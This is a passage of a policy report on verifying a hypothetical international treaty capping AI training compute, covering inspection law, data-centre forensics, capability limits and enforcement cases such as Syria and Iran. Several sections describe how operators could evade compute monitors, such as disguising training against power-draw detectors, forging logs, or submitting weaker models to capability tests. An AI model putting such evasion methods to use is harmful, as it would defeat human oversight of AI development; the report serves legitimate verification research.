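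Before a compulsory inspection, the European Commission has to adopt a formal decision, which its officials show at the door. The decision states what they are looking for, the penalties for obstruction and the company's right to go to court. It must also disclose the facts that the Commission presumes it will investigate, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *Dawn raids by the European Commission*. A court challenge does not normally delay the inspection.

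If the company refuses entry, the national authorities must help the inspectors, with police if necessary. Some countries require a judge's approval first. The judge can check that the Commission's decision is genuine and that the use of force is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but can't question whether the inspection is necessary or demand to see the Commission's evidence. This division would suit an AI treaty. The treaty's council would decide whether to inspect, and a local judge would make sure the inspectors behaved properly, without needing to see State A's intelligence.

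Officials can examine and copy business records in any form, seal rooms and ask staff to explain documents. In 2020 the EU's highest court confirmed that they could copy large sets of data and finish reviewing them in Brussels. Officials can't use a company's confidential advice from outside lawyers.

The European Commission can fine a company up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover for obstructing an inspection. It fined the German energy company E.ON €38 million in 2008 over a broken seal. In 2024 it fined International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million after an employee deleted WhatsApp messages during an inspection. These fines give companies a strong reason to cooperate, but a company hiding something worth billions might accept a fine.

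Even this system has struggled to keep up with technology. The European Commission's *Consultazione Commissione UE 10 luglio 2025* (2025) reports concerns about how effective its investigative tools are, particularly because of digitalisation. Competition officials also mostly look for emails and contracts, which are easier to recognise than traces of a banned computation.

### What existing AI laws allow

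The EU AI Act lets the Commission demand access to general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, its AI Office can evaluate such a model to check that its provider is following the law or to investigate serious risks. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for the most advanced models since 2 August 2026, a year after the rules took effect, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

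*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the European Commission adopted that July, lets the Commission request access to the source code, the model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The Commission can also request every level of access that the provider's own employees have, and tell the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. It sets the deadline in each case, and a provider that refuses can be fined.

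These rules describe technical access to a model, which evaluators could often have from Brussels, and they don't expressly give officials a right to enter a data centre. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 added on-site inspections, but for a different purpose. The new provision, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a*, gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, a body that checks products on sale. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that these powers apply to AI systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model, and to AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including AI used for law enforcement and border management.

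A negotiating draft of the amendments to the AI Act would have given officials access to "premises, documents, employees and data". Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared these powers to those in competition law. But the Act mostly governs what companies put on the European market, and it excludes military uses. Even if the warehouse were in the EU, the Commission might have no power to inspect it if the company kept its new model to itself.

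California and New York both passed laws on the most advanced AI models in 2025, and neither law as signed gives officials a right to enter a developer's premises. Both laws instead require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. State officials who wanted to search a data centre would have to use their ordinary powers of investigation, which usually means going to a judge.

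### A landlord, an operator and a customer

A chemical company usually controls both its plant and what it makes there, but control of a data centre is often divided. Suppose a landlord in State C owns the warehouse, a company in State B owns the chips inside it, and a customer in State D rents the chips over the internet to train a model. The company might not know what the customer is training.

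Under American rules, a site's owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge can consent to a challenge inspection. But US courts have held since 1961 that a landlord generally can't consent to a search of a tenant's rooms. The landlord might be able to show inspectors the electricity meter and the cooling plant, but only the tenant company could let them into the hall that holds the chips. The company's customers have no say over the building but may hold the only keys to their encrypted data inside it.

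State B can order the company to hand over whatever it has, but it can't easily give orders to a customer in State D. It would have to ask State D's government for help, which often takes months. If State D had joined the treaty, a clause could require it to compel the customer to cooperate within the same 24 hours. If it hadn't, inspectors would depend on records that the company could produce without the customer's keys. State B could require every cloud company to verify who its customers are and keep such records.

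Other customers have data on the same machines, so a warrant that covered all 625 racks could expose the files of a hospital or a bank that had nothing to do with the accusation. An American judge might reject such a warrant as too broad. EU privacy law recognises a foreign order to hand over personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, so an AI treaty should state that it counts as one. Inspectors could avoid much of this trouble by asking for billing records first. These would show which customer had used which chips, and the warrant could then name particular racks.

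### Making access a condition of doing business

A government could secure consent in advance by licensing large data centres only if their owners agree to inspections. The Supreme Court already accepts something similar in a few "closely regulated" industries. It said in Barlow's case that people who enter the liquor or firearms trade accept inspection without a warrant because those trades have long been closely supervised.

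AI data centres have no such history, but they might not need one. In a 1981 case about mines, the Court said that the thoroughness of the rules matters more than their age, and gave nuclear power as an example of a new industry that could qualify. But in 2015 it counted only four closely regulated industries and refused to add hotels. A detailed licensing system for data centres might persuade the Court to add a fifth, but treaty drafters shouldn't rely on it.

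The chemical law in the U.S. Code also forbids the government, for any purpose related to the convention, from making a federal contract or benefit conditional on waiving a constitutional right. This protects small firms from pressure to sign away their rights. An AI law could easily copy this wording, which could prevent a licence from requiring advance consent to inspections.

A manufacturer could also sell AI chips only to buyers who agreed to admit inspectors and to impose the same condition on anyone who later bought or rented the chips. This could reach countries outside the treaty, because few companies make advanced chips. But a contract binds only the people who sign it, so it wouldn't cover smuggled chips. A buyer who broke the contract would face a loss of software support or a lawsuit, which could take years. A contract also can't authorise foreign inspectors to enter a country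 whose government objects.

Cloud companies could require customers, through their terms of service, to agree in advance to let inspectors see their usage records. This would probably work better for records than for weights or code, since many customers would switch providers rather than share those.

### Paying for a leaked secret

A company is more likely to cooperate if someone will compensate it for leaks of its confidential information. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts the OPCW from liability when its staff break confidentiality, so the injured company has to seek compensation from someone else.

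The United States has the most generous scheme for companies. A company can sue the US government over secrets that an international inspector takes or reveals, and the government can't claim immunity. The company must give a year's notice, during which officials seek redress through diplomacy. It must then produce enough evidence to make a leak plausible, and the government has to disprove it. If the government is found liable, the inspector responsible faces at least ten years of US sanctions, and a foreign government that encouraged the leak faces at least five, unless the president waives them. An inspector who leaked on purpose can also be barred from the country, along with any spouse and young children.

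British law allows, but doesn't require, a minister to reimburse the costs of an inspection. Australia compensates owners if inspectors damage equipment by operating it carelessly. According to its title, another section of the Australian act disclaims liability for the OPCW's acts and omissions.

Leaks would be harder to prove in AI. If a rival adopted the company's training method six months after an inspection, an inspector might have leaked it, or the rival's researchers might have worked it out themselves. The American court has to consider whether the technology emerged elsewhere within a reasonable time, but that may not settle which happened. Since the government has to disprove a plausible claim, taxpayers could pay large sums for leaks that never occurred. A fund paid for by all the treaty's members would spread that cost and protect companies in countries that can't afford an American-style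 scheme.

### Whose permission the warehouse needs

How quickly State A's request could get inspectors into the warehouse depends on the kind of law State B has passed. The times below are rough estimates for an operator that refuses to cooperate and a government that wants to comply:

| State B's law follows | Who has to approve entry | What a judge has to decide | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
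| The US chemical law | A judge; the president can still refuse | Whether there is probable cause | Four hours for the company's answer, then hours to several days |
| The British act | A minister | Nothing until the inspection is over | A few hours |
| The Australian act | A minister and a magistrate | Whether entry is reasonably necessary | Several hours to a day |
| EU competition law | The authority that orders the inspection, and in some countries a judge | Whether the order is genuine and any force proportionate | No delay at the door if officials prepare the papers in advance |

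The British, Australian and EU procedures could all meet the fictional treaty's 24-hour deadline. The American procedure could meet it only if officials told the company at once and had a judge ready, because the four-hour wait leaves 20 hours to collect sworn evidence and obtain the warrant. State A could help by sending its evidence in a form that a court can use, with the employee's name visible only to the judge.

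If the company fought the case, the delay could be far longer. In Barlow's dispute, 110 days passed between the first refusal and the first court order. A delay that long would give the warehouse time to do about 76 times the banned amount of training. Barlow then ignored the order, and the Supreme Court ruled in his favour more than two and a half years after the inspector's visit. An AI law could shorten the delay by letting the company sue for damages afterwards but not hold up entry, as in Britain, though the US Constitution would probably still require a warrant first.

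State B also needs a legal basis for ordering the company, within an hour, to preserve its records, and most courts can't act that fast. Australian inspectors searching for evidence of a crime can lock up or guard a computer for up to 24 hours while they wait for an expert, but they have to be in the building already. American law has a better model for the first hour. Investigators can tell a cloud or email provider, without a judge's permission, to keep existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order. They don't need permission because the provider hands nothing over until the order arrives.

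## What inspectors can establish inside a data centre

Suppose State B has let the inspectors into the warehouse. They must find out whether anyone there trained a model with more than 10^24 operations without monitoring. No instrument can measure that afterwards, so they have to reconstruct what the chips did from hardware, records and people.

Inspectors can organise their work by counting chip-hours, a method Scher and Thiergart (2024) call "compute accounting" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The operator declares what its chips did, the inspectors check the declaration, and the site passes if too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a violation. At the speed assumed for the warehouse, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 694,000 chip-hours, and the building has 14.4 million in a 30-day month. Inspectors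 therefore have to account for more than 95 per cent of the chip-hours to rule out a single banned run in that month, and 99.6 per cent to rule one out over a year.

The inspectors would probably work in this order:

| Step | What it can show | What it exposes | Ready in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count and identify chips | The site's capacity, and any chips missing from the register | Size and layout of the cluster | Yes |
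| Compare power and cooling with the declared load | Whether the chips were busy | How busy the site is | Yes for total load; tests only for the type of work |
| Examine network links | Whether chips could work together on one run | Cluster design and traffic volumes | Yes for cables; designs only for traffic recorders |
| Secure logs and saved model files | Who used which chips, and what they made | Weights, training methods and customers' data | Yes for copying; no for reading them without learning secrets |
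| Interview staff | Who knew about a run and what it was for | Anything the staff know | Yes |
| Re-run samples of declared work | Whether that work really happened | Weights and inputs, unless a trusted machine hides them | Tests only for answering users; no for large training runs |

### Chips, power and cables

Counting chips requires access to the site but no new technology. Ten inspectors who each spent ten minutes on a rack could check all 625 racks in about ten and a half hours. The site's management software could list every chip in seconds, but the operator controls that software, so inspectors should also open some servers. The warehouse has 2,500 servers with eight chips in each. If one server in 20 held chips that didn't match the list, opening 60 at random would reveal a mismatch about 95 per cent of the time.

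Inspectors would then compare serial numbers with the treaty's register. In the early years, many chips might be missing from it for innocent reasons. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI could trace only 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them.

Electricity records show whether the chips were working. If the company declared half its chips idle during a week when the building drew 28 megawatts, the declaration was false. Inspectors could catch a tampered meter by checking the flow and temperature of the cooling water, because almost all the electricity ends up as heat. At 28 megawatts, that heat would warm about 670 litres of water a second by 10°C.

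It is much harder to work out from electricity use how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, and found that its most energy-intensive operations used about 25 times as much energy as its least intensive. They then paired runs without hidden work with runs that included it but used the same total energy. The hidden work was equal to as much as 41 per cent of the chip's capacity. In the worst case they calculated, it could reach 116 per cent, because hidden work could use a faster number format than the declared work.

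Further checks could cut that worst case to 5.9 per cent, but inspectors would have to re-run the declared work, know the chip's clock speed and assume that the hidden work resembled two AI workloads that the researchers had measured. No method of confirming the clock speed is ready to use. Even if that figure held for all 20,000 chips in the warehouse, the hidden work could reach three times the treaty limit in a month.

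Power readings may be more useful for identifying the type of work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) noted that no published study had measured how often such methods raise false alarms. Several studies have since tried to measure this. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. Their software used five-second recordings to distinguish between training, inference (answering requests with a trained model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. When they disguised the training in four ways, detection stayed at 99 per cent or more for three of them but fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for the fourth. An extra test raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent.

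A different approach is to record a chip's supply current while it does its declared work, then flag readings that differ. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 20,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 2,300 false alarms an hour. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be lawful. And if the operator trains a model while inspectors make the reference recording, the monitor can miss later training.

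A single power meter for the whole building would be relatively easy to install and could help inspectors detect AI training. Chips training a large model together alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the building's power use pulse. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes software that follows this pulse. In tests on simulated power data, it detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a day the software still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. The disguise also increased the computing needed to reach the same result by 93 to 267 per cent, so a 35-hour run would take between 67 and 127 hours on the same chips. Nobody has yet repeated these results at a real data centre.

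All these sensors have to be running during training. An ordinary electricity meter that stores a reading every 15 minutes would miss a one-second pulse. Inspectors who arrived at the warehouse a month after the run could show that the chips had been in use, but not what they had been used for.

The cables provide evidence that lasts longer. Thousands of chips can train one model efficiently only if fast links connect them, so the wiring shows which chips could have worked together. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting training by giving each group of, say, 128 chips fast internal links but only a slow connection to the rest of the site. That connection would be fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow for ordinary large-scale training. One isolated group would need about 226 days to reach the fictional treaty's limit. This control would require only minor changes to existing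 equipment and no access to code. It would be less effective if developers learned to train across slow links, and inspectors would have to seal the cabling to prevent changes after they left.

Inspectors might also want a record of the data that enters and leaves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every outside connection and calculate digital fingerprints of the traffic. The operator would keep the data, and inspectors would hold only the fingerprints. Inspectors could later pick some fingerprints and require the operator to produce the matching data at a protected facility. The operator could watch the line to the inspectors to confirm that it carried only fingerprints, which would help prevent the kind of spying that Iraq suspected. The researchers expect that a small team could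 build a demonstration device in a few months. The device would not stop secret training or catch someone who carried the weights out on a memory stick.

### Records, people and re-run work

Cloud companies already log much of what an inspector would want. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives as examples the types of chip each customer used, the hours of use, the network layout, the power drawn and the data transferred. Inspectors would look for contradictions, such as logs that show chips as idle while the power meter shows a full load.

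The size of a saved model shows how many weights it has, but not how much text the company trained it on. Training a model with 70 billion weights on one trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^23 operations, which is legal, but training it on three trillion would break the limit. Inspectors therefore need the training log or the series of partly trained versions saved along the way. These files would expose the company's secrets, so the two sides could seal copies on site until they agree on how to examine them.

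Interviews need no equipment, and they may be the only way to learn why someone ran a job. Inspectors would question staff separately and compare their answers on dates, chips and customers. To protect training methods, the two sides could agree on the topics beforehand. How well interviews work depends largely on how many people know the secret. If each person who knew had an independent 10 per cent chance of giving it away, a project with 30 people would be exposed 96 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for a project with five. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a government could threaten everyone at once.

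Inspectors can best check an operator's records by repeating some of the work. Until recently, different chips and software seemed to give slightly different answers to the same calculation because they rounded numbers differently, so an operator that cheated could have blamed any mismatch on rounding. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, showed that most inference can be reproduced exactly if the operator records the chip type, model weights, software versions, how it split the model across chips, and how many requests the chips handled together. Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that matched every bit of the results from four types of Nvidia chip in tests on a small model.

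Inspectors would need to repeat only a small sample:

chance of finding a false record = 1 – (1 – share of records that are false)^number checked

If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,200 records gives a 96 per cent chance of finding a false one. A banned run hidden in a month of the warehouse's records would take up nearly 5 per cent of that month's chip time. If every record covered the same amount of chip time, about 60 checks would probably be enough to find it.

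Training is harder to repeat. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) explains that even a different driver can change the numerical results, so an outsider can't retrain a frontier model and check for an exact match. Cankaya's tests didn't cover training, but he notes that leading developers already prefer software that avoids one main source of random variation. If a treaty required such software, inspectors could start from a saved version of the model and repeat a short stretch of its training. Repeating a thousandth of a 10^24 FLOP run would take 320 chips a little over two hours.

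Inspectors couldn't safely re-run the computation on the suspect's own machines, which might return a prepared answer, and the company wouldn't want its weights on State A's machines. The re-run therefore needs a data centre that both sides have checked and neither controls alone, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### What the main studies conclude

Scher and Thiergart think most verification methods need years of research, but they are fairly hopeful because physical access can often replace immature technology. If a chip can't yet report its own location securely, an inspector can count it and leave a camera running. Scher later led the work on the November 2025 AI draft, which relies heavily on this approach.

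*Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states can't yet verify rules on computing in data centres but probably could after five years of serious effort. Its plan requires special-purpose verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that can run checks without revealing the data.

The two reports differ mainly in their assumptions about how much secrecy governments will give up. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and intrusive visits, while Harack and colleagues assume that the rules will cover even military users, who will insist on protecting their secrets. The Oxford timetable from Harack and colleagues therefore seems the better guide to an agreement between the United States and China, unless a crisis makes both governments much more willing to open their sites.

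Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, drew on 18 expert interviews and found six largely separate ways to check compliance. Three depend on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. These are nearly ready to use, but nobody knows how well they would work. The other three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around all three until researchers make substantial progress.

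Their proposals are for projects that use thousands of chips for several months. A run on 5,000 chips for three months would do about 16 times the computing the fictional treaty allows, so the same methods might miss a run just over the limit. The studies also share some authors, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it would be from three unconnected teams. Scher helped write the Oxford report, and Miles Brundage worked on both that report and the six-layer study.

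### What a visit can't settle

If inspectors find 20,000 AI chips in a data centre, those chips could be used to train a medical model or a cyberweapon, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out, whereas the sarin a chemical inspector might find has almost no lawful use. A limit on computing means inspectors don't have to judge intentions, but it treats harmless and dangerous models of the same size alike.

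Research is even harder to inspect. A few people with a small cluster could discover a method that halves the computing power a dangerous model needs, perhaps without ever exceeding the treaty's limit. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that monitored sites could still be controlled as such discoveries accumulated, because inspectors could have the power cut off as a last resort. But smaller and smaller sites would be enough to train a dangerous model, until nobody could find all the hidden ones. A treaty would have to lower its limit over time, and would then cover many more buildings.

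A government might let inspectors count the chips at a military data centre but not read logs that reveal its operations. Harack and colleagues think compliance with detailed rules on AI weapons can barely be verified today, and they expect only limited improvement after five years of work. They advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, so that a visit to one doesn't expose the other.

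### Why a limit on capability is harder to inspect

A treaty could limit what models can do instead of how much computing goes into them. In late 2026, leading AI companies argued over how to measure capability. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's own scores gave competitors a clearer view of its position (quoted in thezvi (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for agreed limits on capability, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin (2026), *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

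To calculate perplexity, a tester shows the model some text and records the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

loss = average of –ln(probability given to the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, or a perplexity of about 2.7. The company's models began solving open mathematical problems once their loss fell to about 0.76, or a perplexity of 2.1, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

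Pachocki prefers perplexity to standard tests because he thinks the tests are open to interpretation and easy to game. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that companies could game perplexity too, and that it misses some of what models can do (Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026)). Each company also tests its models on its own private code, so their scores aren't comparable. Anthropic would rather use several measures.

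Kaplan's strongest evidence is a pair of OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1. The Rupture Brief reports that both have a loss of about 0.904, but that they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The gap in capability came from later training, in which a company rewards a model for good answers. Perplexity measures the model before that stage. Kaplan warned that capping perplexity would push companies towards more of this training, which might be more dangerous.

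A company close to a limit would want its model to look weaker than it was. A secret test that all companies took would make scores comparable, but it wouldn't stop a company from submitting an older model. Inspectors would have to prove that the file they tested was the company's best and that nobody improved it after they left, which they can't do by counting racks. Neither of OpenAI's essays named an outside body to do the checking, though Kaplan suggested placing outside evaluators inside companies.

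A limit on computing is easier to inspect than a limit on capability, but it is a poorer measure of danger. A treaty could use the computing limit to decide which sites and models need closer examination, and then apply capability tests to those.

### Recruiting inspectors

Few people can do this work, and most of them could earn far more elsewhere. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international arms inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers earn $500,000 to $3 million. Five engineers at $1 million each would cost as much as about 48 inspectors at $105,000 each.

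An AI inspectorate wouldn't need to pay everyone at that rate. Electricians, network technicians and forensic accountants could do most of the counting and record-checking. A small group of machine-learning specialists would design the tests and examine training logs. AI systems could help read the logs, provided both sides trusted them.

Companies or governments could lend specialists for a year or two, but they would return to employers who might profit from what they had seen. The treaty could bar them from inspecting their employers' competitors and make them wait before joining one. It shouldn't copy the OPCW's seven-year limit on employment, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame for a loss of expertise. They also expect changes in AI to require new inspection procedures every six to 24 months, so staff would need regular retraining.

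### Three possible reports on the warehouse

**A violation.** The inspectors find a model with 70 billion weights and a log of its training on 12 trillion tokens, which would take about 5 × 10^24 operations, five times the limit. The meter shows a full load on the same dates for just over seven days, which is how long the warehouse would need. The company never told the inspectorate about the run. An engineer confirms the dates, and repeating a short stretch of the training on trusted machines produces the next saved version of the model. No single item would be conclusive, since someone could have copied the model from another site or forged the log, but together they leave little room for an innocent explanation.

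The inspectors find no violation. All 20,000 chips match the register. Billing records and meter readings account for 99 per cent of the past 90 days' chip-hours, and the remaining 1 per cent would allow only about 6 × 10^23 operations. The inspectors repeat 3,200 samples of the declared work, and every result matches. Their report should give the dates it covers, because these checks would not detect an earlier run or one at another site.

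With today's methods, the most likely result is probably an unresolved case. Suppose the chips match the register, but the company has no logs for 12 days and blames a disk failure. The power meter shows a full load throughout those days, which is enough for eight banned runs. Staff say a customer abroad was using the chips for inference, but the customer won't hand over the keys to its data. The inspectors' report should state how many chip-hours are unexplained, who controlled the missing records and what evidence would settle the matter. Baker and colleagues suggest that a treaty could define refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, which might cover the customer's refusal to hand over its keys but not a genuine disk failure. Until someone produced the evidence, the inspectorate could ask State B to keep the disputed chips switched off and check that it had done so with an ordinary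 power meter.

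## Ruling on a violation and penalising a state

Whichever of those three reports the inspectors write, the governing council still has to decide whether State B broke the agreement, and the other members have to decide what to do about it.

### Turning a report into a ruling

Trapp (2019) points out in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the convention never explicitly names the body that decides whether a state has complied. Some of its negotiators thought each government should judge for itself, while others expected the council to rule. Trapp infers that the council can rule, because it decides matters of substance by a two-thirds vote of its full membership (28 of 41), without needing consensus. It must also review the inspectors' report after a challenge inspection and consider whether a violation has occurred. An AI treaty should explicitly give its council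 the power to rule on compliance, because otherwise a state that loses the vote will argue that the council had no right to hold it.

The IAEA's board needs only a majority of the members who vote for or against, so abstentions don't count. The table compares five votes with the number that the chemical council's rule would require:

| Decision | For | Against | Abstained | Two thirds of all members |
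|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA board finds North Korea in non-compliance, 1993 | 28 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| OPCW council gives Syria a deadline, 2020 | 29 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| OPCW conference suspends Syria's rights, 2021 | 87 | 15 | 34 | 129 |
| IAEA board finds Iran in non-compliance, 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 24 |
| IAEA board reports Iran to the Security Council, 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 24 |

The last three decisions would have failed under that rule, although few members opposed them. The nuclear rule seems better for a finding of non-compliance, because a government that only wants to avoid giving offence shouldn't be able to protect a violator by abstaining. The heavier penalties could require two thirds of the votes cast. Neither the accuser nor the accused should vote on either question.

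Heavier penalties should also require stronger evidence. "Reasonable grounds to believe" would be enough for an order to switch off the warehouse's chips, since the council can reverse the order the next day, but broad sanctions should require compelling evidence.

### When a state refuses entry

Refusing a challenge inspection already violates the chemical convention, but the council still has to decide what else to infer from the refusal. An innocent government may refuse because it fears for its secrets. Suppose that guilty governments refuse 80 per cent of the time and innocent ones 20 per cent (these figures are invented too). A refusal would multiply the odds of a violation by four. State A's estimate for the warehouse would rise from 84 to about 95 per cent. If State A had only the power reading, its estimate would rise from 25 to 57 per cent, which is far too low to justify sanctions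 over secret training.

The treaty should heavily penalise governments that refuse an inspection. If inspectors find proof at 60 per cent of guilty sites, a guilty government that admits them has a 60 per cent chance of receiving the penalty for secret training. It does better to refuse unless the penalty for refusal is more than 60 per cent as severe. The treaty could also make a refusal count automatically as a violation after 24 hours, unless the council votes to excuse it.

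A council can also rule that it cannot tell whether a state has complied, as the IAEA's board did over North Korea in 1993. The board didn't have to prove that any plutonium had gone missing. Such a ruling would fit the unresolved report on the warehouse, where 12 days of logs are missing. The council could order closer monitoring because State B had failed to show it complied. It shouldn't impose sanctions for that reason alone, because an honest company could also lose a disk of logs.

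### Questions, deadlines and lost votes

Most violations never lead to a penalty. According to Trapp, the OPCW has dealt with many late declarations and missing national laws through informal questions, technical help and target dates. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state up to ten days to answer a formal question from another member. In Article XI of their draft AI agreement, Scher and colleagues shorten this to five days, with an acknowledgement due within 36 hours, and accept that even five days may be too long.

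If the answer doesn't settle the matter, the chemical council can tell the state to correct the problem by a certain date. If the state misses the date, the full conference can vote to take away some of its rights in the organisation. In serious cases the conference can recommend collective measures such as sanctions, and either body can take the gravest cases to the UN. The convention gives its members no right to use force.

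A deadline for correcting a violation works best when inspectors can check the correction. Inspectors can watch a state burn nerve agent, but they can't confirm that it has deleted every copy of a 140-gigabyte model file. An AI council should therefore set deadlines for things that inspectors can count or read, such as chips and records, and not put much weight on a promise to delete a model.

### Syria, 2013–26

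In August 2013 a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. The United States put the toll at more than 1,400 and threatened air strikes. Within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under a deal between the United States and Russia, and it declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. By the end of June 2014 international teams had removed or destroyed the declared stock.

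But Syria's declaration had gaps, and the attacks continued. A joint team from the UN and the OPCW named those responsible until Russia vetoed the team's renewal in November 2017. OPCW members got round the veto the next June by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation name perpetrators itself. In April 2020, its investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine.

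That July the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and sites behind those attacks and to fill the gaps in its declaration. Syria did neither. On 21 April 2021 the conference took away its rights to vote, to stand for the council and to hold office in the organisation. Syria still had all its duties, including the duty to admit inspectors.

Bashar al-Assad's government had still not met the conditions when it fell to a rebel offensive in December 2024. The new government cooperated with the inspectors and corrected the declaration. On 9 July 2026 the council restored Syria's rights by adopting a Qatari proposal with 66 co-sponsors, according to *OPCW Executive Council Adopts Draft Decision by Qatar to Reinstate Syria's Rights* (Qatar's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

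The suspension did little harm to Assad. It didn't end the attacks either, since all those that OPCW investigators have blamed on Syrian forces took place before 2019. It may have helped after he fell, by giving a government that wanted recognition a reason to work towards getting the suspension lifted. The threat of air strikes in 2013 did more to disarm Syria than any vote, but it came with an offer Assad could accept, since joining the convention let him stay in power.

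The case also shows how slow the process is. Four years passed between the attacks on Ltamenah and the suspension, and most of that time was spent creating a body that could identify who was responsible.

### Iran, 2002–26

In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran didn't comply, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

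The sanctions hurt Iran's economy and probably helped bring it to negotiate, but they didn't stop it from building centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. It had a few hundred in 2006 and about 19,000 by 2015. That year it agreed to limit enrichment and accept closer inspections in return for relief from sanctions. Donald Trump took the United States out of the deal in 2018 and restored American sanctions, including secondary sanctions, which penalise third parties for dealing with Iran. Iran began breaking the deal's limits a year later.

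Meanwhile, inspectors were asking about places Iran had never declared. One was a warehouse in Turquzabad, on the edge of Tehran, which Israel's prime minister had publicly named in 2018. Samples taken there in 2019 contained particles of processed uranium. Inspectors also found traces at other undeclared sites, although Iran barred them from two of these for months. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), Western officials suspect that the traces come from a secret weapons programme that ended in 2003. Iran denies ever seeking a bomb.

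On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate with this investigation. Iran responded the same day by announcing another enrichment plant. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next morning, and the United States joined in on 22 June.

According to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, the strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running. No resolution had achieved that. But Iran has since kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Before the war it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short step from the 90 per cent used in weapons and enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they hadn't seen it for almost a year and a half.

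IAEA inspectors were due to visit the new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds any nuclear material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

Iran has kept inspectors out, and its ambassador told the IAEA's board that American and Israeli attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". Iran has also accused the agency of passing secrets to its attackers, according to The Jerusalem Post. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director-general, rejected the safety argument, pointing out that his inspectors had worked throughout the war in Ukraine. The refusal looks like a political choice, but the bombing gave Iran a reason that Russia and China were willing to accept.

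The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By June an interim deal seemed to give inspectors a way to return. Grossi signalled that they would visit the enrichment sites, but Iran insisted that this could happen only after a final agreement (Associated Press' *UN nuclear boss says inspectors will visit Iran sites* (2026)), and no visit followed.

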